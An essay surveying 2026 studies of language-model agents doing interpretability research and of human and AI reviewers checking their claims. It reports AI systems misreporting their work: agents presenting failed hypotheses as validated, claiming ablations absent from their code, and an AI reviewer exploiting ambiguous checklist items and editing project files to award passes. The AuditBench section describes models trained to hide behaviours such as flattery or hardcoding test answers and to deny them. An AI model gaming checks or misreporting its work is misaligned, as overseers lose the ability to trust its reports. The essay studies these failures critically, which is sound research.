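*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent built to explain what each component of a known circuit does. HyVE starts with a few examples of the target's inputs and outputs and a list of the components that matter. It can call helper functions to view attention patterns and activations, or to run ablation, patching and interchange interventions. It can also write its own code.

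One target reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began by comparing the outputs of the target's first MLP for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of one another. HyVE hypothesised that the MLP detects "x" and wrote down the resulting predictions. It then replaced the MLP's activation for an "x" with its activation for a "c", and vice versa. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, so HyVE recorded the hypothesis as supported.

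If the result is unclear or the expected effect doesn't appear, HyVE has to reject the hypothesis and propose another. It gets three hypotheses per component and five attempts to run code in each stage. If the third hypothesis fails, HyVE keeps it as a tentative explanation and moves on. But in the prompt for the final summary, Khan and colleagues tell the agent that all components "have been validated", so the agent can end up presenting a failed hypothesis as a validated one.

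### A menu without the right test

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. For each concept, the agents had to find the feature that best represents it in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B. Their only tool ran texts of their choosing through the model and returned either the most active features or the activations of any features they named. Each agent tried every concept three times.

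Tan and colleagues scored the submitted features for selectivity, which is 0 if a feature does not separate texts with the concept from other texts and 100 if it separates them completely. They also steered the model with each feature and measured how much more the output expressed the concept than with no steering or with a random direction. Among the agents, Kimi K3 had the highest selectivity score, 92.91, close to the 98.92 of the experts' features. Grok 4.6 had the highest steering score, 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features.

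Tan and colleagues take the second gap as a sign that agents lag in causal validation. But the agents couldn't validate anything causally, because they couldn't steer the model before submitting a feature. They had to choose by activation, and features that detect a concept well often steer badly. Some of the experts' features also came from public steering presets, so people had already picked them for their ability to steer, which the agents couldn't test. The gap shows how well agents can find a steering feature from activations alone, and it is little evidence of which test they would have chosen. An agent limited to activations can still avoid a validity error by claiming only that its feature detects Portuguese.

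### Tool descriptions that interpret the result

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a similar agent with four tools: the logit lens, attention patterns, activation patching, and a function that lists token positions. The agent decides when to stop, and it ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. Its instructions require patching, which is a sensible guard against relying on observation alone. But Haklay and colleagues also tell the agent, in the patching tool's description, what each result means.

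All three of their rules can fail on the toy network, if we treat y as the score of the right answer.

| Effect of the patch on the right answer | What the agent should conclude | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Its probability rises | The component was interfering, and removing it would help | When c = −1 and e = +1, replacing h1 with +1 raises y from −0.5 to 1.5, but setting h1 to 0 leaves y at −0.5 |
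| Its probability falls | The component is necessary for the best performance | When c = e = +1, replacing h1 with −1 lowers y from 1.5 to −0.5, but setting h1 to 0 leaves y at 1.5 |
| No change | The component has no influence, or both activations carry the same information | When c = e = +1, replacing h2 with −1 leaves y at 1.5, although the two values differ and h2 takes over when h1 is 0 |

In the first two rows, the backup makes up for the loss of h1. The agent couldn't discover this with its patching tool, because the tool only inserts activations from other prompts and h1 is +1 or −1 on every input, so patching never removes h1. For the third result, Haklay and colleagues advise the agent to try other prompts that carry different information. That helps if the two activations matched, but no choice of prompt would reveal the backup.

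HyVE found such a backup when Khan and colleagues tested it on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE first proposed that one attention head in layer 16 was a main route for the third number. Ablating the head did not lower accuracy, so HyVE rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with two stronger ones, and accuracy fell further than it did with only those two removed. In the researchers' own experiments, it fell from 41% to 12%. An agent that knew only the two explanations in the last row of the table could have stopped after the first ablation and reported that the head had no influence.

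Haklay and colleagues also give the agent a rule for inferring what an activation encodes. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and the agent inserts an activation from a prompt about Austria. Under the rule, if "Vienna" becomes more likely, the agent should conclude that the activation encodes the country. But an activation that already encoded the answer "Vienna" would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, the agent could insert the activation into a prompt asking for Italy's language and check whether the model answers "German".

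Haklay and colleagues did not compare agents with different tool descriptions, so their results don't show how often these rules lead to errors. Whatever the error rate, they could easily fix the problem by adding backup components to the list of explanations and giving the agent an ablation tool.

### The agent's own choice of experiment

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to measure how well HyVE works when it has suitable tools. The benchmark contains 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. Each transformer implements a short program, so the researchers know what every component does. HyVE had to assign each component to one of five role categories, describe what it did, and describe the overall task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

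The researchers also examined the intermediate steps for 17 of the components. One researcher rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. Two raters judged whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis, and again the lower rating counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
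| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role categories are easier to guess than they look, because three apply only to MLPs, two apply only to attention heads, and each group has one common category. Labelling every MLP a "mapper" (it transforms each position separately) and every head an "aggregator" (it summarises several positions) would be right 64% of the time.

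The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but their plans for testing those hypotheses were less sound. In the transformer that computes the fraction of "x" letters, a head in the second layer averages the first MLP's signal over the positions so far. One agent hypothesised that this head reads those signals and turns them into a running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and measure how the model's answers changed. This would show that the head matters but not how it combines the signals. One of the final descriptions of this head wrongly stated that it attends mainly to the "x" positions, when it attends equally to all positions so far. Looking at the attention weights would have shown this.

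An agent can often describe the task correctly without testing anything, because it can work out the task from the examples. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, accuracy on the task fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In the prompt for the final summary, they also tell the agent to trust the examples if its findings conflict with them.

The researchers then gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same information and underlying model but without HyVE's fixed stages. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE, 76.7% of the time, but did worse on the individual components. It intervened on the transformer in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without ever loading the transformer.

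This is the clearest case of an agent choosing the wrong method, since the question was what the components do and the agent could have run an intervention. HyVE avoids the mistake because its instructions require an intervention, so its better record doesn't show that the underlying model can recognise when an intervention is needed.

Requiring an intervention did not prevent every such error. On the Llama circuit, Khan and colleagues included four components that seem to promote the right answer under the logit lens but hardly matter when removed alone. For example, the MLP in layer 31 had the answer among its top five tokens on 57% of prompts, yet ablating it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the ten components.

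| | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

According to Khan and colleagues, Gemini often treated logit-lens readings or positional signals as causal. At least three of its seven errors must concern components other than the four decoys, so the logit lens alone doesn't explain its score. Gemini also had to run interventions, so it seems to have given observations too much weight relative to the intervention results. It had been the best of the four models at describing the tasks of the small transformers. That success did not carry over, although this test covered only ten components in one circuit.

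### Failed code and misread numbers

An agent can choose a good experiment and fail to carry it out. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, and it left more hypotheses unresolved than the other two commercial models. Typical mistakes were mismatched array shapes, misused library functions, and token positions off by one because of the marker at the start of the text. Better helper functions could prevent many of these mistakes without changing how the agent reasons.

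Most such failures are also easy to notice because the program stops with an error message. Position errors are more dangerous because code that patches the neighbouring token may run normally and return a believable number. The success rates in the table measure only whether the code ran.

Misread numbers are harder to catch, since both the experiment and the code are fine. In SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for Portuguese on a Portuguese sentence and its translations, which is a good comparison. The feature activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), with 1.19 on the Spanish. Opus 5 submitted the feature anyway, and the feature's steering score was zero.

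Yet Opus 5 handled a similar result well when it searched for a cat feature. One candidate activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose a better one.

GLM-5.2 made a mistake like the Portuguese one while looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and got an activation of 70.25, which it dismissed as negligible in its report. Tan and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks the format of clinical documents. When they steered the model with it and asked for a self-introduction, the model produced a rambling medical history.

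Running more experiments would not necessarily have helped. Kimi K3, which had the best overall score, wrote about 39 test texts per concept, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and came sixth. A fixed rule might help more. A program could, for example, reject any feature that is more active on a control than on the target text. This would have stopped the Portuguese submission without relying on the agent's judgement.

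### Tools left unused or followed too closely

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied how much a tool helps an agent find a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests, and then trained the models not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use at most one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

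With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that let it give the model raw text to continue made almost no difference, partly because the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When a second model wrote a varied set of opening texts and the agent received all the continuations at once, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Both versions use the same kind of text completion, but in the second the agent did not have to think of good inputs.

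Agents relied too heavily on some other tools, including one that gave them summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. They were better at spotting models that defer to users (41 runs against 17), but their overall success rate was lower, at 30.9%.

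A tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered the agents' success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating them. A confession under steering shows how the added vector changes the output, so treating it as a true report of the model's behaviour is a validity error. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how readily the model confesses when disturbed.

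Sparse autoencoder features sometimes gave agents a useful topic to ask about. Agents with chat alone identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When agents also saw a list of active features, several of which concerned AI policy, they asked about that subject and succeeded in 8 runs. But for a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the features pointed to competitive programming, and the agents asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

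AuditBench never gave the agent more than one extra tool at a time, so it measures how well the agent uses a tool but hardly tests how it would choose between several. Haiku 4.5 is also a small and now old model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help.

### Whether activation decoders improve predictions

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviours that nobody had planted, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours that their agents had to find. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which indicates that the original names had caused most of the errors.

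The researchers used such experiments to test whether tools that read activations help an agent predict a model's behaviour. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text.

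None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the change in AUROC compared with reading only the conversation ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across the settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. The overall result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the prompts and settings.

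The tools' outputs influenced the agents' answers, but they misled the agents about as often as they led them to the right answer. The outputs usually mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agents had to answer a question about an intervention using descriptions of what was present in the activations.

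Karvonen and colleagues left out patching and steering because using them would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. Their study therefore doesn't test whether agents would benefit from having interventions among their tools. It also covers only behaviours that researchers can test by editing the prompt. Decoders would be most valuable for behaviours that can't be tested that way, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers consider their result a bad sign for those behaviours too.

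An agent that wants to explain one odd behaviour can start by guessing causes and testing them with edited prompts, which takes fewer resources than decoding activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well models could guess causes without a decoder, using four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

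### Comparing agents' choices with experts'

None of these five studies gives agents and experts the same question and the same methods to choose from, then compares their choices. Haklay and colleagues compare the agent's final explanations with published ones, but this comparison doesn't cover how the agent arrived at its explanations.

The closest measure is Khan and colleagues' rating of experimental plans. Two computer science graduate students rated the agents' plans but wrote none of their own. They often disagreed, with a weighted kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the models' ratings therefore mean little. Because HyVE had to intervene, the ratings also can't show whether an agent would notice that a question needs only a probe, or no access to the activations.

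A direct test would need to include such questions. Before running anything, agents and experts would each name a method, a control and the strongest claim they could make, so that failed code and misread numbers couldn't affect the comparison. Other experts would then judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

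## Who catches mismatched claims: human experts and AI reviewers

Language models learn about interpretability from published papers, and researchers often grade agents by comparing their explanations with those in the papers. If human experts make claims stronger than their evidence supports, agents can learn to do the same and graders can reward them for it. Judging how well humans and AI reviewers catch each other's errors therefore requires first checking how well human experts match their own claims to their evidence.

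### How published papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They placed each claim on the causal ladder twice, once according to what the method can establish and once according to the claim's wording. The gap is one rung when researchers patch an activation and then claim to have found "the circuit", and two rungs when they train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" a concept.

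Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% had a two-rung gap. Only claims based on observational methods, such as probing, can have a two-rung gap, because those methods start on the bottom rung. Just 36 claims were based on such methods, and 23 of them had one. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because claims in abstracts had them about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% and 52.9%).

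Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then reclassified them using the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and set a target in advance of more than 0.6. The models reached 0.66 when classifying methods but only 0.56 when classifying wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and Opus 4.5 found only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. People checked 43 claims against the papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for minor errors such as the wrong location.

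The rate also depends on what counts as a gap. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" used as a name, don't count. The researchers' own checklist for authors treats "encodes" as a claim of association, so a probing paper that used the word would have no gap under that checklist. Calling a component "necessary" after ablating it is a gap only if necessity belongs on the third rung, which is open to dispute.

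Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The rate is based on the strongest claim a reader could take from the wording, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". One paper they used to calibrate the rules claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods could not establish that much, but several groups have replicated its findings. The wording still matters for agents, because language models learn from the text and have no access to what the authors meant.

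Lin and Liu looked for a section stating the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. They deliberately chose ten papers, which one person classified, and found no such section in any of them. Eight of the papers relied at least partly on a validation score where the statement should have been. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were written to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

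A second audit covered 30 papers and also found no such section, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would probably have missed one. The smaller audit, which searched the main texts, is better evidence on this point. In the second audit, either 19 or 26 of the 30 abstracts put a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu say neither sample can show how common these practices are across the field.

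### Grading agents against published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested whether their agent could reproduce the explanations of six published circuits. The agent described each component, and GPT-5 picked the published description that fitted best. As a baseline, the researchers gave the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed batch of experimental results and asked it for an explanation in a single pass. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component and did about as well as the baseline.

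The agent's own experiments may have added little, or the test may have been unable to detect what they added. Some of the matching is certainly easy. For a circuit that continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the published account has two groups of components, attention heads that attend to the starting year and MLPs that raise the probability of later years. A description that mentions attending to the year is enough to identify the right group, whatever experiments it was based on.

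The published answer may be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 natural texts, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still have some basis, because it came from sentences about two people, where the head may behave differently, and 42% could be far more than a typical head would score. But an agent scored against the published label would lose marks for accurately reporting the inconsistency.

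Groups of components raise the same problem. In the published account of a task about which object is in which box, 40 attention heads fetch the right object. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples and found that some didn't fit this description. One of their three checks is weak, because they treat a rise in the right answer's probability after a patch as proof that the head had been suppressing that answer. The other two are based on where the head attends and which objects its output favours.

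### Memory as a rival explanation

When the researchers asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without running anything, it listed the heads by layer and number. Its lists of name movers and S-inhibition heads matched the published groups exactly, but it added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but made more mistakes.

A reader could not have detected this from the agent's reports. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary. Its score was also imperfect, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model is working from experiments alone.

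Informed guessing is harder to rule out than recall. Claude said it didn't recognise the task about boxes, yet it often outlined an algorithm much like the published one. It could have guessed, because researchers have explained only a small number of circuits in detail and such simple tasks have a limited number of sensible solutions.

To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them:

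result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

For the logit lens, shuffling means randomly reassigning the probabilities among the tokens. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell substantially for both the agent and the single-pass baseline once α exceeded 0.7, so both were using the results. If the agent had worked purely from memory, its accuracy would have stayed the same even at α = 1.

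Accuracy barely changed for α below 0.7, which could mean that memory made up for the missing information or that the real pattern was still visible. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head's output gives the right name a probability of 0.8 on every prompt. At α = 0.7, the right name keeps about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while a random token gets about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The random token is more probable on each prompt, but it changes from prompt to prompt, so anyone comparing ten prompts could still see that the head copies the name.

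The drop at high noise shows that evidence can override memory, but it doesn't show how much memory helps when the two agree. An agent might remember the right explanation and abandon it when the results contradict it. Testing agents on networks that no paper has described, such as the small transformers in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, prevents them from recalling particular heads, although they can still guess from the examples.

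### Checking groups without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They first swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), then separately the weights that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between the two heads is

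½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the next-token predictions change and is 0 if they stay the same.

These distances show whether a proposed grouping is coherent. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The *silhouette score* is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all heads. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

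| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure reflects real structure. The agent again had no clear advantage over the single pass. Results varied a lot between runs. For acronyms, each system's best run scored 0.30, well above the published grouping, so the measure could help a researcher choose among runs.

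It can't show whether an explanation is right, since a coherent group gets the same score whether its description is true or false. Interchangeable parts may also play different roles. In the toy network, h1 and h2 both copy c, so exchanging the weights that compute them changes nothing and the distance between them is 0. But the output follows h1 and normally doesn't depend on h2.

### A reviewer that runs the code

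A reviewer can examine the work itself instead of comparing its conclusions with a published answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer based on Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and tests whether the findings hold on new models or data. A separate session repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

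They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent replicated known results. In another ten, an agent explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published. The reviewer ran three times on each project, answering up to 23 yes/no questions each time. A project failed a question if it failed it in any run.

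Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more, though the paper's breakdown by category implies different totals, 69 of 86 and 68 more. All three human reviewers co-wrote the study. Only one person reviewed each project, so we can't know how often two people would have agreed, which is the natural benchmark for an AI reviewer.

At least some of the additional failures are real. In a project on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer noticed nothing wrong. Other additional failures are more debatable. The AI reviewer and the humans agreed about redundant code in only 30% to 40% of projects, leaving roughly 20 disagreements. Bai and colleagues explain that the AI reviewer objected to copied blocks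 of code where people did not, so redundant code could account for over a third of the 51 additional failures.

The human reviewers also rated MechEvalAgent's assessments at least 4.7 out of 5 on average in every category. They even rated its verdicts on redundancy highly, although they had usually reached the opposite verdict themselves. Its reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to a detailed explanation from their own team's system. It would take independent raters to tell which.

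Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the humans was above 80% in each category, and it fell when the reviewer had less access.

| Reviewer | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads the code but can't run it | – | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Reads only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Bai and colleagues summarise this as a drop to about 45% without code access or execution, but the size of the drop varied sharply by category. A reviewer with only the report did almost as well on coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the results and are justified. Performance fell most on questions that require running something. A reviewer that can't try a finding on a new model can't confirm that it generalises, and the reviewer that only read the code failed 87% to 90% of projects on those items, compared with 3% to 10%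 for the full version.

Agreement is also high partly because most items passed. The humans marked about 42 of roughly 300 reproducibility items as failures, so a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, more often than MechEvalAgent did. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures that the humans found, which is a more informative measure.

### Which items test the inference

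A project can be executed perfectly and still contain a validity error. Suppose an agent trains a probe for refusal, reports its accuracy with error bars, and concludes that the model uses the information the probe detects. The code runs, the numbers replicate, and the same accuracy appears on a second model. Only a checklist item about whether the method supports the conclusion could catch the mistake. The table sorts some of the checklist items by whether they could catch this kind of mistake and gives the share of projects that MechEvalAgent failed.

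| Item | Failed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The authors justify their design choices and conclusions | 23% | Fit between question and method, if the reviewer knows what would count as support |
| Tests confirm the claimed function of each component | 10% | Fit, for circuits only |
| The method follows the instructions | 10% | Fit only if the instructions asked for the right method |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3% | Consistency |
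| Key results come with a measure of uncertainty | 80% | Statistical reporting |
| The code runs without errors | 73% | Execution |
| Replicated numbers fall within 5% of the originals | 37% | Execution |
| The finding holds on a new model | 10% | Scope |

At most three of the 23 items directly concern fit, and none covers whether a control rules out a rival explanation. The most common failures are in execution and statistical reporting, so the headline totals provide little information about validity errors.

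The first item did catch some mismatched claims. In one project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. MechEvalAgent pointed out that this control contradicted the claim, while the human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient. In another project, an agent said its results "strongly" supported a proposed indirect-object circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. Both reviewers objected, and again only MechEvalAgent gave the number.

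Some mismatches are visible only in the code. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025), who co-wrote the study, described agents that claimed to have run ablations missing from their code, or that called a check causal when it involved no intervention. One "validation" only tested whether a component was on the list of components supplied at the start. To catch this, a reviewer must read the code and know what a validation should involve, but doesn't need to run anything. The study can't show how much reading the code helps here, because the version that could read the code but not run it never judged coherence.

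### What human reviewers add

People found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported that a neuron contributed +0.13 across the whole task, and a human reviewer noticed that the figure came from translation alone. This is close to a validity error, because the number was real but the claim covered more than the experiment did.

Human reviewers also made mistakes. One criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without justification, but the code showed that the agent had switched only after the first model failed to load. Human reviewers spent 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours on human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent took about half an hour for the agents' projects and an hour for the human ones.

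The AI reviewer is biased towards passing work. Bai and colleagues report that it tended to exploit ambiguous checklist items to award a pass, and that in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify one. They restricted its access and tightened its instructions, which mostly stopped the editing. Tan acknowledged in the same talk that the team did not know how to evaluate the reviewer.

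Outside interpretability, too, AI reviewers seem to be strongest on code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several said AI reviewers had found discrepancies in the code, and one thought this was the only thing they had done better than very good human reviewers.

Kim and colleagues' study of descriptions for sparse autoencoder features provides more direct evidence on experts checking automated interpretations. Judged against the study's reference labels, a rule based only on automatic scores identified 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern. Individual experts, whose results were extended to unseen features by a classifier, identified 67% to 87%. But the experts also accepted fewer of the good descriptions, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the rule.

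None of these studies measures how often experts catch an agent's validity errors, because nobody knows how many such errors the reviewed work contained. Researchers could find out by taking sound projects and planting errors in half of them. They would leave the code and numbers unchanged but make the conclusions claim more than the evidence supports, for example by replacing "decodable" with "used". Independent experts and AI reviewers would then judge every project without knowing which ones had changed. The unaltered projects are as important as the altered ones, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

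The order in which reviewers see material may affect their judgements. One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study read the automated descriptions before looking at the text that activated each feature, and later reversed three of their own judgements. The two who looked at the text first did not have this problem. With only three experts, this is only suggestive, but it takes little effort to have reviewers write down what an experiment supports before they read the agent's conclusion.
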